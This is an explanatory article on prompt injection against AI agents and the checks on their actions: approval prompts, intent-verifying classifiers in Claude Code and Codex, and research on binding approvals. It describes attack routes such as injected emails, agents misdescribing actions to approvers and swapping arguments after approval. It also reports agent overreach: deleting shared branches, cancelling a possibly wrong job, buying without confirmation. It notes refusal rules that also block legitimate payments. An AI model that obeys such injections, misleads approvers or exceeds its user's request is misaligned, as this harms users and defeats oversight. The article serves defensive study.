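# Prompt injection and the checks on what AI agents do for their users

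## Prompt injection and checks on what the user wants

An AI agent is a language model that can act for a user by calling tools, such as an email account, a web browser or a payment service. Prompt injection is text that someone writes to make such a model do something its user or operator did not ask for. An agent routinely reads messages and web pages from strangers, and it can also send or delete emails and make payments, so a few sentences in an email may cause it to pay someone. Developers therefore place checks between what an agent reads and what it does. Some are programs that compare a proposed action with the user's request, and others require a person's approval before the agent acts.

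Meta's Muse and OpenAI's Dots brought personal AI agents to the general public in 2026. Hed Kovetz, a cybersecurity expert interviewed for CBS News' *Should you trust personal AI agents with your money and data?*, would like an agent's help with his email and bills but does not trust these products with his accounts. He said that somebody could take advantage of the agent, or that the agent could go beyond what he had told it to do. The same check has to deal with both dangers, although only the first involves an attacker.

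### How an agent works

*Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes the cycle inside Codex, OpenAI's programming agent. A program around the model assembles a prompt containing standing instructions, descriptions of the available tools and the user's request. The model then generates either a reply to the user, which ends the turn, or a request for a tool call. If it requests a tool call, the program runs the tool, adds the result to the end of the prompt and queries the model again. One turn can include hundreds of tool calls. Anthropic documents the same loop for its programming agent, Claude Code.

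Suppose a user asks an agent to pay the plumber's latest invoice. The model outputs a request to search the inbox, and the program runs the search and adds three emails to the prompt. The model then produces a payment order from a prompt that contains every word of those emails, whoever wrote them. Text that Codex reads at an early step can also affect a much later one, because Codex sends the earlier conversation with each new request and condenses it to a summary only when it grows too long.

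The model only produces a request to transfer money, and the surrounding program carries it out. A check can run on the request before the program acts on it.

People check this process far less often than the agent acts. In *Trustworthy Agentic AI*, Syed, Ahmed and colleagues (2026) include this infrequent oversight in their working definition of an agentic system. They also point out that a reader can usually catch and correct a chatbot's false statement, while the same error in an agent with access to a bank account may lead to an action that is hard to reverse. Consequential actions are those that are costly or hard to undo, and the standard examples are making payments, deleting data and sending private data.

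### One stream of text

Special markers divide a prompt into labeled roles. Bolin lists four in descending order of priority: system, developer, user and assistant. Agents add a role for tool output. *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* (Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell, 2026) describes the intended scheme, in which tool output may inform the model but must never command it. For example, an email from the plumber can supply an amount but has no authority to order a payment.

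Nothing in a language model enforces the scheme. Willison (2022) proposed the name "prompt injection" in *Prompt injection attacks against GPT-3* by analogy with SQL injection, an old attack in which someone types part of a database command into a website form and the database runs it. Programmers can reliably prevent SQL injection by passing the command and the visitor's entry to the database separately, so that the database never treats the entry as a command. Willison hoped for a similar separation in language models, but by April 2023 he had added a note that it looked extremely difficult, if not impossible, on current architectures.

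In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, argues that a database separates instructions from data, whereas a language model only predicts the next token (a word or piece of a word) from all the text so far. Role markers, and training that teaches a model to respect them, add this distinction to a technology that doesn't have it built in. He concludes that programmers may never be able to close off prompt injection as they did SQL injection.

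Ye and colleagues looked for the distinction inside the models. They wrapped identical passages of web text in different role markers and trained simple classifiers to tell from a model's internal activity which marker surrounded a passage. Since the words were the same each time, the classifiers could learn only the effect of the markers. When Ye and colleagues applied them to injected text, the classifiers assigned it to the role it imitated, not the role its markers gave it. The markers do affect the model's internal activity, but writing style has the same effect more strongly. Across 1,000 attempts to make an agent leak data, the share that succeeded rose from 2% where this confusion was lowest to 70% where it was highest. This is a correlation, but it is steep and fits David C's account.

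It also affects how to interpret a good score on a security test. A model may ignore an injection because it has identified the text as outside material, in which case the wording should not matter. It may instead ignore the injection because the text resembles attacks from its training, in which case a new wording may get through. Ye and colleagues argue that present defences work mostly in the second way.

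### Injection, jailbreaks and overreach

The US standards agency NIST (2025) distinguishes direct from indirect prompt injection by what the attacker controls. In a direct attack, the attacker is the system's main user and types instructions that override those of the operator, such as the company whose chatbot it is. In an indirect attack, somebody else is the user, and the attacker controls a document, web page or other resource that the system will take in. To take David C's example, a job applicant who hides instructions to a recruiter's screening software in a CV is attempting an indirect injection.

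Willison's 2022 examples of prompt injection were direct. In *Not what you've signed up for* (2023), Greshake, Abdelnabi and colleagues introduced indirect prompt injection and demonstrated it on real products, including Microsoft's Bing chat. They argued that a model that retrieves documents blurs the line between data and instructions, so an attacker can reach a stranger's system by leaving text where the model will find it. OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026) described attacks shifting from blunt commands toward something closer to the social engineering that fraudsters use on people.

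One attack that outside researchers reported to OpenAI in 2025 was a courteous work email with a plausible background story. It succeeded half the time in tests with one user request. Such a message contains few suspicious phrases for a filter to detect. OpenAI observes that the filter must now detect a lie, often without the context that would expose it.

Writers often confuse prompt injection with jailbreaking, as Willison (2024) complained. In a jailbreak, the user tries to get content that the developer has forbidden. NIST classes jailbreaks among direct attacks, and the two use overlapping techniques, but they need different remedies. Checking whether an action matches what the user wants does not stop a jailbreak, because the user wants the forbidden output. The check is useful when the attacker is someone other than the user, so it is best suited to indirect injection.

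Checking an agent's actions against what the user wants is also useful when there is no attacker. An agent overreaches when it goes beyond the user's request without anyone prompting it to. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a case from the company's internal log in which a user asked for a clean-up of old branches (parallel versions of a software project). The agent started deleting branches on the shared server, though the user may have meant only the copies on their own machine. Anthropic separates two causes of overreach. An overeager agent understands the goal but takes more initiative than the user would approve, for example by using a password it found. An agent may also make an honest mistake about how far the effects of an action reach, and treat a shared resource as its own. Overreach can be harder to spot than an attack because every step looks like sensible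 work on the user's problem.

### The clerk who can give refunds

OpenAI bases its approach to defence on how firms manage their staff. For example, a customer-service clerk may be able to issue refunds and gift cards. The employer wants the money to go to people whose parcels came late or broken, but some customers will lie about a refund that never arrived, and a few will make threats. The employer gives the clerk rules for such cases but expects that some customers may still fool the clerk, so it also sets a limit in the payment system that the clerk cannot raise. If the limit is $50, a customer who fools the clerk can get no more than $50.

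Security engineers would call the customer's message a source, meaning a way for an outsider to influence the system, and the refund function a sink, meaning a capability that does harm in the wrong circumstances. An attacker needs both. OpenAI's *Understanding prompt injections* (2025) gives an example in which a user asks an agent to answer the night's emails, and one of those emails steers it into finding the user's bank statements and sending them to the attacker. Incoming mail is the source and outgoing mail is the sink. The attack would fail if the agent couldn't send anything, or if it could read only the user's own notes.

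David C relays a simple rule from a discussion between Willison and another developer: when a model processes text from some party, its privileges should drop to that party's. Applied strictly, the rule would stop an email assistant from doing much with email. Frontier Model Forum's *Emerging Security Practices for AI Agents*, an issue brief from an industry body, acknowledges the same drawback when it recommends narrowing what agents can reach. Most developers want their agents to keep risky capabilities, so they add a check before the agent can use them. OpenAI says users should be able to expect that agents will not take dangerous actions or transmit sensitive information silently or without safeguards.

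The comparison with the clerk is imperfect because agents are harder to protect in two ways. A cap can limit the money lost to refunds, whereas leaking a single bank statement may do all the harm. A human clerk also knows which words came from the customer and which from the manager, but a language model cannot reliably tell them apart. OpenAI nevertheless expects a maximally intelligent model to resist manipulation better than a person does, while David C regards the weakness as inherent. For present systems, they give much the same advice, which is to assume that some attacks will work and to limit what those attacks can do.

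### Comparing the action with the request

An intent check is any test of whether a proposed action is what the user asked for. When software runs the test, it is called intent verification. For example, in Anthropic's auto mode, a second model reviews the programming agent's riskier commands. In action confirmation, the agent pauses and the user approves or refuses the action. OpenAI's ChatGPT agent does this before completing a purchase.

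Both are attractive because the check does not have to recognise an attack. If the user asked to pay the plumber and the agent proposes a transfer to an electrical-goods shop, the two do not match, whether the cause was a malicious email or a mistake. A forged invoice in the plumber's name is harder to catch because the user did ask to pay the plumber. The check then succeeds only if the person or system performing it knows which bank account is really the plumber's.

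An agent's action can also be checked against what the user authorised only if the authorisation is definite. What the user has authorised, and within what limits, is called the delegation. "Pay the plumber's latest invoice" is a narrow delegation. OpenAI warns that broad instructions like "review my emails and take whatever action is needed" make it easier for hidden content to mislead the model. They also weaken the check, since hardly any action falls clearly outside them. Even a short instruction can be ambiguous. In another case from Anthropic, a user told the agent to cancel "my job" on a shared computing cluster, and the agent chose the job with the closest name and tried to delete it. The user had authorised a cancellation, but perhaps not of that job, which could have belonged to a colleague.

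### Misses, false alarms and tired approvers

Every check lets some dangerous actions through, stops some harmless ones and takes time. Suppose an agent proposes 1,000 actions in a month, of which 20 are dangerous, and a check stops 17 of those 20. Its miss rate, the share of dangerous actions that it lets through, is 3 out of 20, or 15%. The check also stops 49 of the 980 harmless actions, a false-alarm rate of 5%. (Many sources call these the false-negative and false-positive rates, and use "recall" for one minus the miss rate, here 85%.) Because harmless actions vastly outnumber dangerous ones, 49 of the 66 actions that the check stops, or about three in four, are harmless.

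A developer can usually lower either the false-alarm rate or the miss rate by accepting a rise in the other. Anthropic's reviewer has two stages, a quick filter that leans toward blocking and a slower model that re-examines whatever the filter stops. With the filter alone, Anthropic measured a false-alarm rate of 8.5% on 10,000 real commands from its own staff and a miss rate of 6.6% on real cases of overreach. With both stages, the false-alarm rate fell to 0.4%, or from about 850 needless stops to about 40, and the miss rate rose to 17%. The miss rates are based on only 52 dangerous actions, so one action changes them by about two percentage points. Whatever the sample, though, the second stage can never reduce misses, because it can release actions that the filter stopped but cannot stop any that the filter released.

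The acceptable balance between false alarms and misses depends on what the agent is doing. A false alarm over a calendar entry means an extra click for the user, but the user may lose money if the check misses a bad bank transfer. Syed and colleagues sort agents into four tiers of risk for this reason, and warn that safeguards fit for the lowest tier are often kept unchanged when the software is used in higher ones.

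Needless prompts can also raise a human approver's miss rate through approval fatigue, the decline in attention as a person answers more and more approval prompts. A program can examine its thousandth command as closely as its first, but a user who has seen 49 harmless prompts among 66 has learned that the answer is usually yes. Adding more confirmations may therefore make an agent less safe. The Frontier Model Forum worries that prompts which people passively click through create an illusion of oversight.

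Developers also have a commercial reason to care, because users notice every interruption but notice a miss only when something goes wrong. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) announced that software review would replace most approval prompts for subscribers. It presents the design as a balance between avoiding harmful actions and avoiding unwanted interruptions.

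## How agents ask people to confirm an action

Auto mode removes most approval prompts for programmers, but many agents still ask the user before they spend money, delete files or send messages. Suppose an agent has found the plumber's invoice and proposes to transfer $240. Either the model or the software around it must decide whether the transfer needs approval, and one of them must write the description that the user reads. A program should then make the transfer only if the user accepts. A malicious email can influence any of these steps that the model performs, so a confirmation is more reliable when the model controls less of it.

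### Models trained to ask

Operator, a browser agent that OpenAI released in January 2025, relied on its model to ask for confirmation. The *Operator System Card* (2025) describes a policy that ranks actions by how much harm they could do and how easily someone could undo them. Searching for shoes needed no approval, but buying them, sending an email or deleting a calendar event did. The model also wrote the question. In one published example, a user asked Operator to delete every email under a certain label. Operator replied that it had selected the emails and was about to delete them, and asked whether to proceed. The user could check this statement against the browser window.

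OpenAI added these confirmations mainly to catch the model's own mistakes. Before adding any safeguards, it gave the model 100 tasks of the kind it expected from users and found 13 errors. Users could have reversed eight of them within minutes. The other five were harder to undo or possibly serious, including an email to the wrong person and a medication reminder with the wrong date. OpenAI estimated that confirmations cut the risk from mistakes by about 90%. Across 607 test tasks, Operator asked for confirmation in 92% of the cases where it should have, so a 90% cut would require users to catch nearly every mistake they were asked to confirm.

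ChatGPT agent, which absorbed Operator in July 2025, asked for confirmation about as often as Operator did. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025) gives a rate of 91.0%, against 90.8% and 92.1% for two versions of Operator. OpenAI considers 91.0% an underestimate because many of the apparent failures were errors in the test. The rate was higher for the most consequential actions. It was 100.0% for financial transactions and for changes to permissions, such as who can open a shared document, and 99.9% for high-stakes messages. Neither product is still available, and OpenAI's help page *ChatGPT agent* directs users to newer tools called ChatGPT Work and cloud browser.

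OpenAI reported these rates as evidence about mistakes, not about attacks. During an attack, the model that has to ask for confirmation has also just read the malicious web page. In separate tests with the visual browser, ChatGPT agent ignored 95% of irrelevant instructions on web pages but resisted only 67% of attempts to make it fetch private data and send it out. Those figures cover the model alone, without monitors and other safeguards. Still, text that can cause a model to collect someone's data may also cause it to skip the confirmation.

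An agent trained to ask for confirmation can also fail to ask when no attacker is involved. The NZ Herald published a journalist's account of OpenAI's Operator agent buying eggs without the required confirmation. OpenAI replied that Operator had made a mistake and that the company was examining why the agent occasionally failed to ask.

### Watch mode and refusals

OpenAI backed up the model's questions with watch mode. On sensitive sites such as webmail, Operator's software paused the agent whenever the user became inactive or left the page. In ChatGPT agent, watch mode stayed on for the rest of the task once the agent was working in, for example, a logged-in bank account. The pause works even if the model doesn't recognise a step as risky. However, the user still has to pay attention, because software can detect when someone leaves the page but not when they stop reading it.

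OpenAI also trained its agents to refuse the riskiest tasks, even when the user asks for them. Operator refused banking transactions and other high-stakes tasks in 94% of test cases. ChatGPT agent refused 89% of high-stakes financial tasks such as account transfers, compared with 92% and 98% for the two versions of Operator. A refusal leaves no prompt for a tired user to approve. But refusal is also a trained behaviour with the same weakness, and it stops the agent from doing legitimate tasks, such as paying a plumber by bank transfer.

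### Questions that software enforces

In Bedrock, Amazon's service for building agents, software triggers the request for confirmation. According to AWS's *Get user confirmation before invoking action group function*, the developer switches on confirmation for particular functions while building the agent. When the model requests one of those functions, Bedrock returns the details of the call to the developer's application, and the user confirms or denies it. The function runs only if the user confirms. The application sends the user's answer back to the agent, which can take a denial into account in its next step.

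AWS recommends this feature as a defence against prompt injection. Instructions in an email may cause the model to request a transfer, but they cannot change a setting the developer chose in advance. The setting protects only the functions the developer thought to include. It also applies to a whole function, so it treats a $5 payment to a regular supplier the same as a $5,000 payment to a stranger. The best reason to leave part of the decision to a model is that it can take such differences into account.

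OpenAI's *Managing app permissions in ChatGPT* lists four permission levels for connected apps. At the strictest, ChatGPT asks before reading or changing anything in the app. At the second, it can read freely but must ask before making changes. The third also allows low-risk actions without asking, and the loosest allows every supported action. Software can easily enforce a distinction between reading and writing, but deciding which actions are low-risk is harder and takes judgement. OpenAI doesn't define the term, but advises that an action may need review if it can affect another service, expose sensitive information or be difficult to undo.

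When ChatGPT asks the user to confirm an action, it shows a card that describes the app and the action. "Allow once" authorises only that action. "Always allow" also authorises supported future actions, so a single tap can give ChatGPT very broad permission. OpenAI doesn't offer this option to members of managed workspaces or for actions that need additional safety review. ChatGPT may also deny a sensitive action without showing a card.

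Newer browser tools follow a similar pattern. MacStories' *Hands-On with ChatGPT Work’s New Cloud Browser Feature* reports that the agent asks before using a website by default, and that consequential actions need a separate confirmation regardless of the user's website settings. The actions that require confirmation have changed little since Operator. OpenAI's *Using site tools in the ChatGPT desktop app* names purchases, deletions and sharing personal information.

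A software trigger can be much more precise when the danger is specific. An agent can leak data just by opening a link, because a web address can contain private information and the site's owner can see which addresses visitors request. OpenAI's *Keeping your data safe when an AI agent clicks a link* (2026) describes software that checks links an agent is about to open automatically against an index of public web addresses, which a crawler found without access to anyone's conversations. If the exact address is in the index, it is unlikely to contain this user's secrets, so the agent opens it. Otherwise, the software either tells the agent to try another site or warns the user that the link is unverified and may include information from the conversation.

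OpenAI decided that a list of trusted sites would not be enough, because a trusted site can redirect visitors elsewhere and a strict list would cause enough false alarms to bring on approval fatigue. OpenAI's index of web pages avoids most of these false alarms because it includes obscure pages as well as famous ones. The index protects only against data leaks through the web address itself, and an indexed page may still contain lies or malicious instructions.

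### When Dots ask

OpenAI's Dots, launched in September 2026, look for useful things to do without waiting for a request, so a user may have given no instruction to compare a proposed action with. OpenAI's *How we build safety, security, and privacy into dots* (2026) lists two controls for this: custom rules, in which users set their preferences, and a separate check before a dot acts. OpenAI's *Introducing dots* adds action review and approvals. In an example from OpenAI's *Bringing dots to more people in ChatGPT*, a dot notices that a television the user bought a few weeks ago is now $300 cheaper. It checks the shop's price-match policy unprompted, but starts a refund request only after the user approves.

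Purchases have a stricter procedure. Steele (2026) reports in *OpenAI rolls out ChatGPT Wallet to let Dots AI agents make purchases* that the wallet replaces the user's card details with a payment token. The user reviews the items and the total, selects a card and approves the purchase with a security check such as a face or fingerprint scan. Instructions hidden in an email cannot supply that scan. Steele notes that OpenAI nonetheless aims to give agents more control over purchases in time.

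### What the approval refers to

A fingerprint proves that someone approved something, but not that the description on the screen was accurate or that the program then acted as described. To cover both gaps, Kodathala, Pollishetty and Cargill (2026) propose in *Approve What, Exactly?* that an approval protects an action only if a compromised agent cannot produce the approval and the approval commits to exactly the action that runs. They take the second condition from European payment rules, which tie the code that a customer enters to the amount and the payee, and void the code if either changes.

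Asking for confirmation in the agent's own chat can fail the first condition, because other people may be able to write there. Kodathala and colleagues cite a case from *Agents of Chaos* (2026), for which Shapira and colleagues spent two weeks attacking agents to find their weaknesses. One agent asked twice for confirmation before a destructive reset, but both confirmations came from the outsider who had requested the reset.

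The second condition requires trusted rendering, meaning that software outside the agent's control writes the description from the actual tool call. Suppose a user asks an agent to email a report to their boss, and a compromised agent adds a hidden copy to an attacker. The agent's description leaves out the extra recipient but is otherwise correct. Kodathala and colleagues showed this case to 15 language models acting as approvers, a role that some products already give to software. All 15 approved the email when they saw the agent's description but refused it when they saw a card that listed both recipients.

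An accurate description is of little use if the action can change after the user approves it. Binding is the requirement that the agent run the same action the user approved. Suppose a user approves a $240 payment to a plumber, but without binding, the program stores only that the payment was approved. Anyone who can edit the stored payment before the agent resumes can then send the money somewhere else.

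Kodathala and colleagues audited ten runtimes, the programs that run the agent loop, and found that this weakness was common. They could measure binding in eight approval mechanisms. Three passed, one passed in part, and four allowed the action to be changed after it was approved. The descriptions shown to approvers were also weak. Using the Model Context Protocol, a widely used standard for connecting models to tools, they produced identical approval requests for a payment of 10 to one account and a payment of 10,000 to another, and both payments went through once the approver accepted. The standard directs sensitive requests to a different mode from the one they tested. They did not test Claude Code, Codex or Cursor. A careful developer could close several of the gaps they found.

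### A gateway outside the agent's reach

To measure what each protection contributes, Kodathala and colleagues built a reference design called Agent Step-Up, or ASU. A gateway on a separate machine controls access to mail servers, payment services and anything else through which the agent could do harm. It would handle the plumber's invoice as follows:

1. The agent sends the gateway its proposed call, a payment of $240 to a certain account, and may attach an explanation.
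2. The gateway rewrites the call as a standard record, Δ, which contains the tool, every argument, all the recipients, the user and an expiry time. The agent's explanation is not part of Δ.
3. The gateway computes h = SHA-256(Δ). This digest is a short fingerprint of the record, and in practice no two different records have the same one.
4. A policy allows the call, denies it or demands approval. Triggers include a new recipient, a large amount, and a series of small payments that add up to a large one.
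5. If the call needs approval, the user opens a card on their phone that the gateway has written from Δ. The user approves with a passkey, a secret key on the phone, which signs a message containing h, the approval's identifier and a random number for one-time use.
6. The gateway verifies the signature, marks the approval as used and runs the stored Δ. If the agent has meanwhile submitted different arguments, their digest does not equal h, and nothing runs.

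The card shows hidden characters, lists every recipient in its title and puts the agent's explanation in a collapsed box marked as untrusted. If the user refuses, the payment does not happen, but a misled agent could ask again. ASU therefore allows one pending card per session and locks the agent out after three refusals. None of the seven runtimes that Kodathala and colleagues could test had any such limit, and in five of them the model could make 20 confirmation requests in a single turn.

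A user can also tick "allow similar" to create a standing permission. The gateway writes the permission's terms, which fix the recipient and cap the amount, the number of uses and how long it lasts. This makes it much narrower than an "Always allow" button for a whole account.

### What the tests found

When an approval did not name a specific action, four kinds of attack succeeded every time, including swapping the arguments after approval and using one approval twice. All four failed every time against ASU, which binds each approval to a specific action. This is expected, since a bound approval cannot authorise anything else, but defences in this field rarely eliminate an attack instead of making it less frequent.

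Trusted rendering, in which the gateway writes the confirmation card instead of the agent, greatly reduced successful attacks in simulations where the approver checked the card against the task. Kodathala and colleagues replayed 609 combinations of task and attack from AgentDojo, a public benchmark for prompt injection, and had the agent lie about what it was doing. When the simulated approver compared the card perfectly with the task, attacks succeeded 54% of the time if the agent wrote the card and 3% if the gateway did. When the simulated approver believed the agent's explanation, the rate was 54% with either card, because the gateway's card still included that explanation. Removing it lowered the rate to 5%.

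The 15 language models did read the trusted fields. They refused 30% of attacks when they saw only the agent's description and 98% when they saw the gateway's card. They also refused 16% of harmless requests when they saw the card, but none when they saw only the description. In 88 of those 103 refusals, the models objected to placeholder text that the experimenters had used in place of real messages. Without those 88, the false-alarm rate would have been about 2%. It is still plausible that the card increases false alarms, because more detail gives an approver more to object to.

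These tests used simulated users, so they do not measure how often a person would notice a wrong account number, and their results depend on the rates of inattention that the experimenters chose. One result is still relevant to any product that offers to remember an approval. For a simulated user who approved without reading 30% of the time, the "allow similar" option raised the success of one attack from 30% to 70%, because one careless tap also authorised later payments. Another simulated user gave in to repeated requests in 45% to 60% of sessions even with ASU's limits, and in every session without them.

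Showing the trusted card on a phone instead of the agent's own computer added almost no protection. The two did equally well in 137 of 140 comparisons, and the standing permissions explain the other three. But Kodathala and colleagues never let the attacker take over the computer's display, which is the attack a phone would protect against. They recommend a second device when the agent's computer may be compromised or when someone may later need proof of the approval.

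### What the proof covers

Kodathala and colleagues also analysed ASU with Tamarin, a program that proves properties of security protocols for any number of sessions. In their model, the attacker controls the agent, including every call it makes, and can send any message to the gateway. Tamarin proved that if an action runs under an approval, the user approved that same action beforehand. It also proved that each approval leads to at most one execution, and that anyone with the user's public key can verify which digest the phone signed.

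The first of these results depends on three assumptions. The user must decide from the trusted part of the card, ignoring the agent's explanation. Only the phone's owner may register the first passkey. The web page that requests the signature must display the matching card, because a phone signs a passkey request without showing its contents. Using Tamarin, Kodathala and colleagues found an attack when they dropped any one of these assumptions. If the user relies on the agent's explanation, for example, the agent can describe a payment of 500 to an attacker as a payment of 5 to a friend, and the user's approval produces a valid signature for the payment of 500.

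No proof can show whether users behave as the first assumption requires, so that has to be tested empirically. The proof also covers only a model of the protocol, and the roughly 5,600 lines of Python that implement the gateway could still contain bugs.

### Signed payment mandates

Google's Agent Payments Protocol, or AP2, applies the same idea to shopping and makes the approval a signed document. As Kodathala and colleagues describe it, the user sees the contents of the cart on a trusted display and then signs them as a mandate, typically with a key held in hardware. Anyone with the right public key can check whether a purchase matches the mandate, whereas an ordinary confirmation leaves at most a note in the agent's records that somebody clicked yes. For purchases made while the user is away, the user signs an open mandate, which states constraints that software can enforce, such as the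 permitted payee and a budget.

Google's reference implementation rejected every attempt by Kodathala and colleagues to make a mandate cover a different payment. Each amount is a single whole number, so an attacker cannot hide a large payment behind a second figure that cancels it out, and payees are matched by identifier instead of name. They did find two weaknesses. The sample card shows the merchant's chosen name, but the mandate binds the identifier, so two different merchants can look the same to the user. The sample code also leaves developers to keep a running total of spending, and without one, two payments of $200 can both pass under a budget of $300.

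Even a valid signature on a mandate does not guarantee that the transaction is what the user intended, as Aviv and colleagues point out in a 2026 security analysis of AP2 that Kodathala and colleagues cite. A user fooled by a forged invoice will sign a mandate for the wrong account, and the payment will match the mandate exactly.

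## How software checks an action against the user's request

Approval cards and mandates work only if a person reads them. In intent verification, software decides instead, so it needs something to compare the proposed action with. Several products have a second model read the user's messages and judge whether they cover the action. Some research systems write a plan from the user's request before the agent reads anything else, then compare each action with the plan. Another approach tracks where data came from, regardless of what the request means, and blocks an action if a stranger's text could have influenced it.

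An incident from Anthropic's log shows how much these methods differ. A user asked an agent to "clean up old branches". Anthropic reports that the agent selected branches on the shared server by matching a pattern, then issued the command to delete them. The user hadn't said which branches were old or whether the clean-up should include the server.

### Claude Code's auto mode

Claude Code sorts actions with fixed rules before any model judges them. According to Anthropic's documentation, it first applies the user's own rules, which can allow a command, forbid it or require the user's approval. It then allows actions that only read data and edits to files in the project folder, except for certain protected files. Programmers can review these edits with version control. Almost everything else, including most shell commands and web requests, goes to a second model called the classifier.

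A broad allow rule could let harmful commands bypass the classifier. Many users, for instance, allow every command that starts with "python", and a Python program can do almost anything on a computer. Claude Code therefore suspends broad rules in auto mode. It keeps narrow ones, such as permission to run the project's tests, although Anthropic warns that even a narrow rule can let a destructive option through. Users can send nearly all shell commands to the classifier, but then they have to wait for its decision on each one.

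Auto mode also uses a program called a probe to scan files, web pages and command output before the agent reads them. If a passage looks like an attempt to take control of the agent, the probe adds a warning that the content is suspect and that the agent should return to the user's request. The agent still reads the passage, so the classifier has to catch any attack that works despite the warning.

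The classifier has two stages. The first is a quick filter that gives a one-word answer, and only the second, slower stage reasons before deciding. Their prompts differ only in the last instruction, so the second stage can reuse most of the computation from the first. Both stages used Claude Sonnet 4.6 in March 2026, and the default is now Sonnet 5.

The prompt tells the classifier to judge what a command would actually do. If the agent writes a program and then runs it, the classifier has to consider the program's contents, and it treats several commands chained together as one action. It then applies rules written in plain English, in this order:

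1. Hard blocks, such as the one on sending private data outside, apply whatever the user asks for.
2. Soft blocks cover other dangerous actions, such as force-pushing, which can overwrite the history of a shared branch.
3. Exceptions, which users and companies can add to, lift particular soft blocks.
4. An explicit request from the user lifts any soft block that remains.

Even a hard block depends on the classifier recognising the action. For actions that must never run, Anthropic advises companies to write permission rules, which Claude Code enforces before it runs the classifier.

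A request counts as explicit only if it directly and specifically describes the action. "Clean up the repo" does not authorise a force-push, but "force-push this branch" does. Telling the agent "you can force-push" is not enough either, because it does not name the branch. An approval normally covers one action, so the next force-push needs its own approval.

Prohibitions are easier to give. If the user writes "don't push", the classifier blocks pushes that the default rules would allow, and the agent cannot lift the ban by deciding that some condition has been met. However, the classifier finds the ban by rereading the conversation each time, so the ban can be lost if Claude Code condenses a long conversation and drops the message.

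When the classifier blocks an action, the agent receives the reason and an instruction to find a safer approach instead of working around the block. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user for approval. If the user approves the action, auto mode resumes. Claude Code also blocks an action when the classifier fails to give a usable answer.

In an unattended run, Claude Code may have nobody to ask. In the March design, it ended the run when it reached either limit. According to the current documentation, it refuses the action but lets the agent continue and try again, though each new attempt must still pass the classifier.

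### What the classifier does not read

The classifier receives the user's messages, the agent's tool calls (apart from simple lookups) and the standing instructions in a file called CLAUDE.md. Claude Code removes the agent's prose and the results of its tool calls from this input.

Anthropic removes the agent's prose because it could persuade the classifier to allow a bad action. For example, the agent might write that the user implicitly approved a deletion earlier, or that a shared branch is its own. Anthropic also removes the tool results because an attacker's text reaches the agent through them. If a file tells the agent to send the project's passwords to a web address, the classifier never sees the file, but it can still flag the action because the user didn't ask for it.

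An attacker can still influence the classifier indirectly, since the agent writes its tool calls after reading the attacker's text. Claude Code ignores auto-mode rules in a project's own settings files, because a downloaded project could otherwise grant itself permissions. But a project can also contain a CLAUDE.md file, which is another possible route for an attacker. Anthropic notes that instructions in that file steer both the agent and the classifier.

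Removing the tool results also removes information the classifier sometimes needs. If an agent cancels a job called "abc123" and the user never mentioned that name, the classifier can't check whether the agent looked it up or invented it. The classifier also blocks certain deletions when the command refers to a folder by a variable whose value isn't in the classifier's input. The agent can clear that block by writing out the folder's full path.

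Anthropic has since given the classifier some of the missing facts, but not the agent's account of them. Before a command that could discard unsaved work runs, Claude Code itself checks whether there is any and passes the result to the classifier. In August 2026, Anthropic added a check on whether code is about to go to a public, private or trusted destination. Both facts come from software, so the agent can't misreport them.

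Anthropic also tested the classifier with more and less input. Adding the agent's prose and the tool results made it worse at catching overreach, perhaps because a longer transcript gives the agent's framing more influence. With only the tool calls, it missed the fewest dangerous actions but blocked things that users had plainly requested, because without the user's messages it could judge only whether an action was dangerous.

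An agent can start a subagent to do part of a task. The subagent receives the main agent's instructions where a user's message would normally be, so anything the main agent ordered would look authorised. To prevent this, the classifier checks the assignment before the subagent starts, each action the subagent takes, and then its report. If the classifier flags the report, the main agent still receives it, but with a warning.

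### What "clean up" authorises

For the old branches, the classifier would read the user's request and the command to delete branches on the server, but not the list of branches. *Auto mode for Claude Code* (Willison, 2026) quotes the default rules from the March release, which list deleting remote branches as a soft block. The user's own words could therefore permit the deletion if they were specific enough.

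Under Anthropic's rules, the user's request is not specific enough to authorize deleting branches from the server. It mentions neither the server nor any particular branch, and the user may have meant only local copies. Auto mode blocks the deletion, and the agent can tidy the local copies or ask the user. If the user then names the branches and says to delete them from the server, the classifier should allow it.

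Auto mode assumes that the first instruction came from the user, but not that it is complete. If the user hasn't mentioned a risky step, the classifier should treat it as unauthorised. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier identified the danger but treated weak evidence of consent as enough. For example, it could take "clean up the PR", a request to tidy a proposed set of changes, as permission to force-push.

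Willison is unconvinced by protections that rely on AI, because a model can give different answers to the same input. He would rather run programming agents in a sandbox, a workspace where fixed rules limit their access to files and the network.

### Codex and Chrome

Codex has such a sandbox. By default, the agent can read files, edit those in permitted folders and run local commands, but it has no network access. According to OpenAI's *Auto-review*, a separate reviewer agent answers instead of the user when the agent asks to go beyond these limits. In one snapshot of 10,000 actions at OpenAI, 720 needed review.

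The reviewer never judges the other actions. If the agent misunderstands a request and ruins a file in a permitted folder, Auto-review does not intervene. The sandbox limits the damage, but doesn't compare the edit with what the user wanted.

In *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (2026), Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues explain that OpenAI uses a separate reviewer because training pushes the main agent to complete tasks, so it may treat a request for approval as an obstacle. The reviewer only decides whether a particular action should run. It considers the likely harm and the user's intent, and can approve a risky action that the user explicitly requested.

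OpenAI gives its reviewer much of what Anthropic removes. The reviewer reads the agent's visible updates and relevant tool results, though not its hidden reasoning, and can look up missing facts. Before judging the deletion, it could therefore see which branches the agent had found. But it may also read an attacker's text and the agent's arguments for the action. Trębacz and colleagues report that testers misled the reviewer into approving some commands, but do not link this to any particular input.

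Deleting branches on a server requires network access, so under the default settings the request would go to the reviewer. Like auto mode's classifier, the reviewer would have to decide whether "clean up old branches" amounts to an explicit request. If it refuses, the agent must find a safer alternative or ask the user. Codex stops the agent's turn after three refusals in a row, or ten among the last 50 reviews. The user can approve one retry of a refused action, but the reviewer may refuse again if company policy doesn't let users override it.

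Google's browser agent separates its checker from web content more strictly. *Architecting Security for Agentic Capabilities in Chrome* (Parker, 2025) describes a model called the User Alignment Critic, which checks each action the agent proposes. The critic receives only metadata about the action and no unfiltered web content, so text on a malicious page can't reach it directly. If the critic vetoes an action, it gives feedback to the planning model, which tries again. After repeated failures, the planning model can return control to the user. In Claude Code and Codex, by contrast, ordinary software counts the refusals. Google Cloud describes the same critic in Chrome's auto browse feature.

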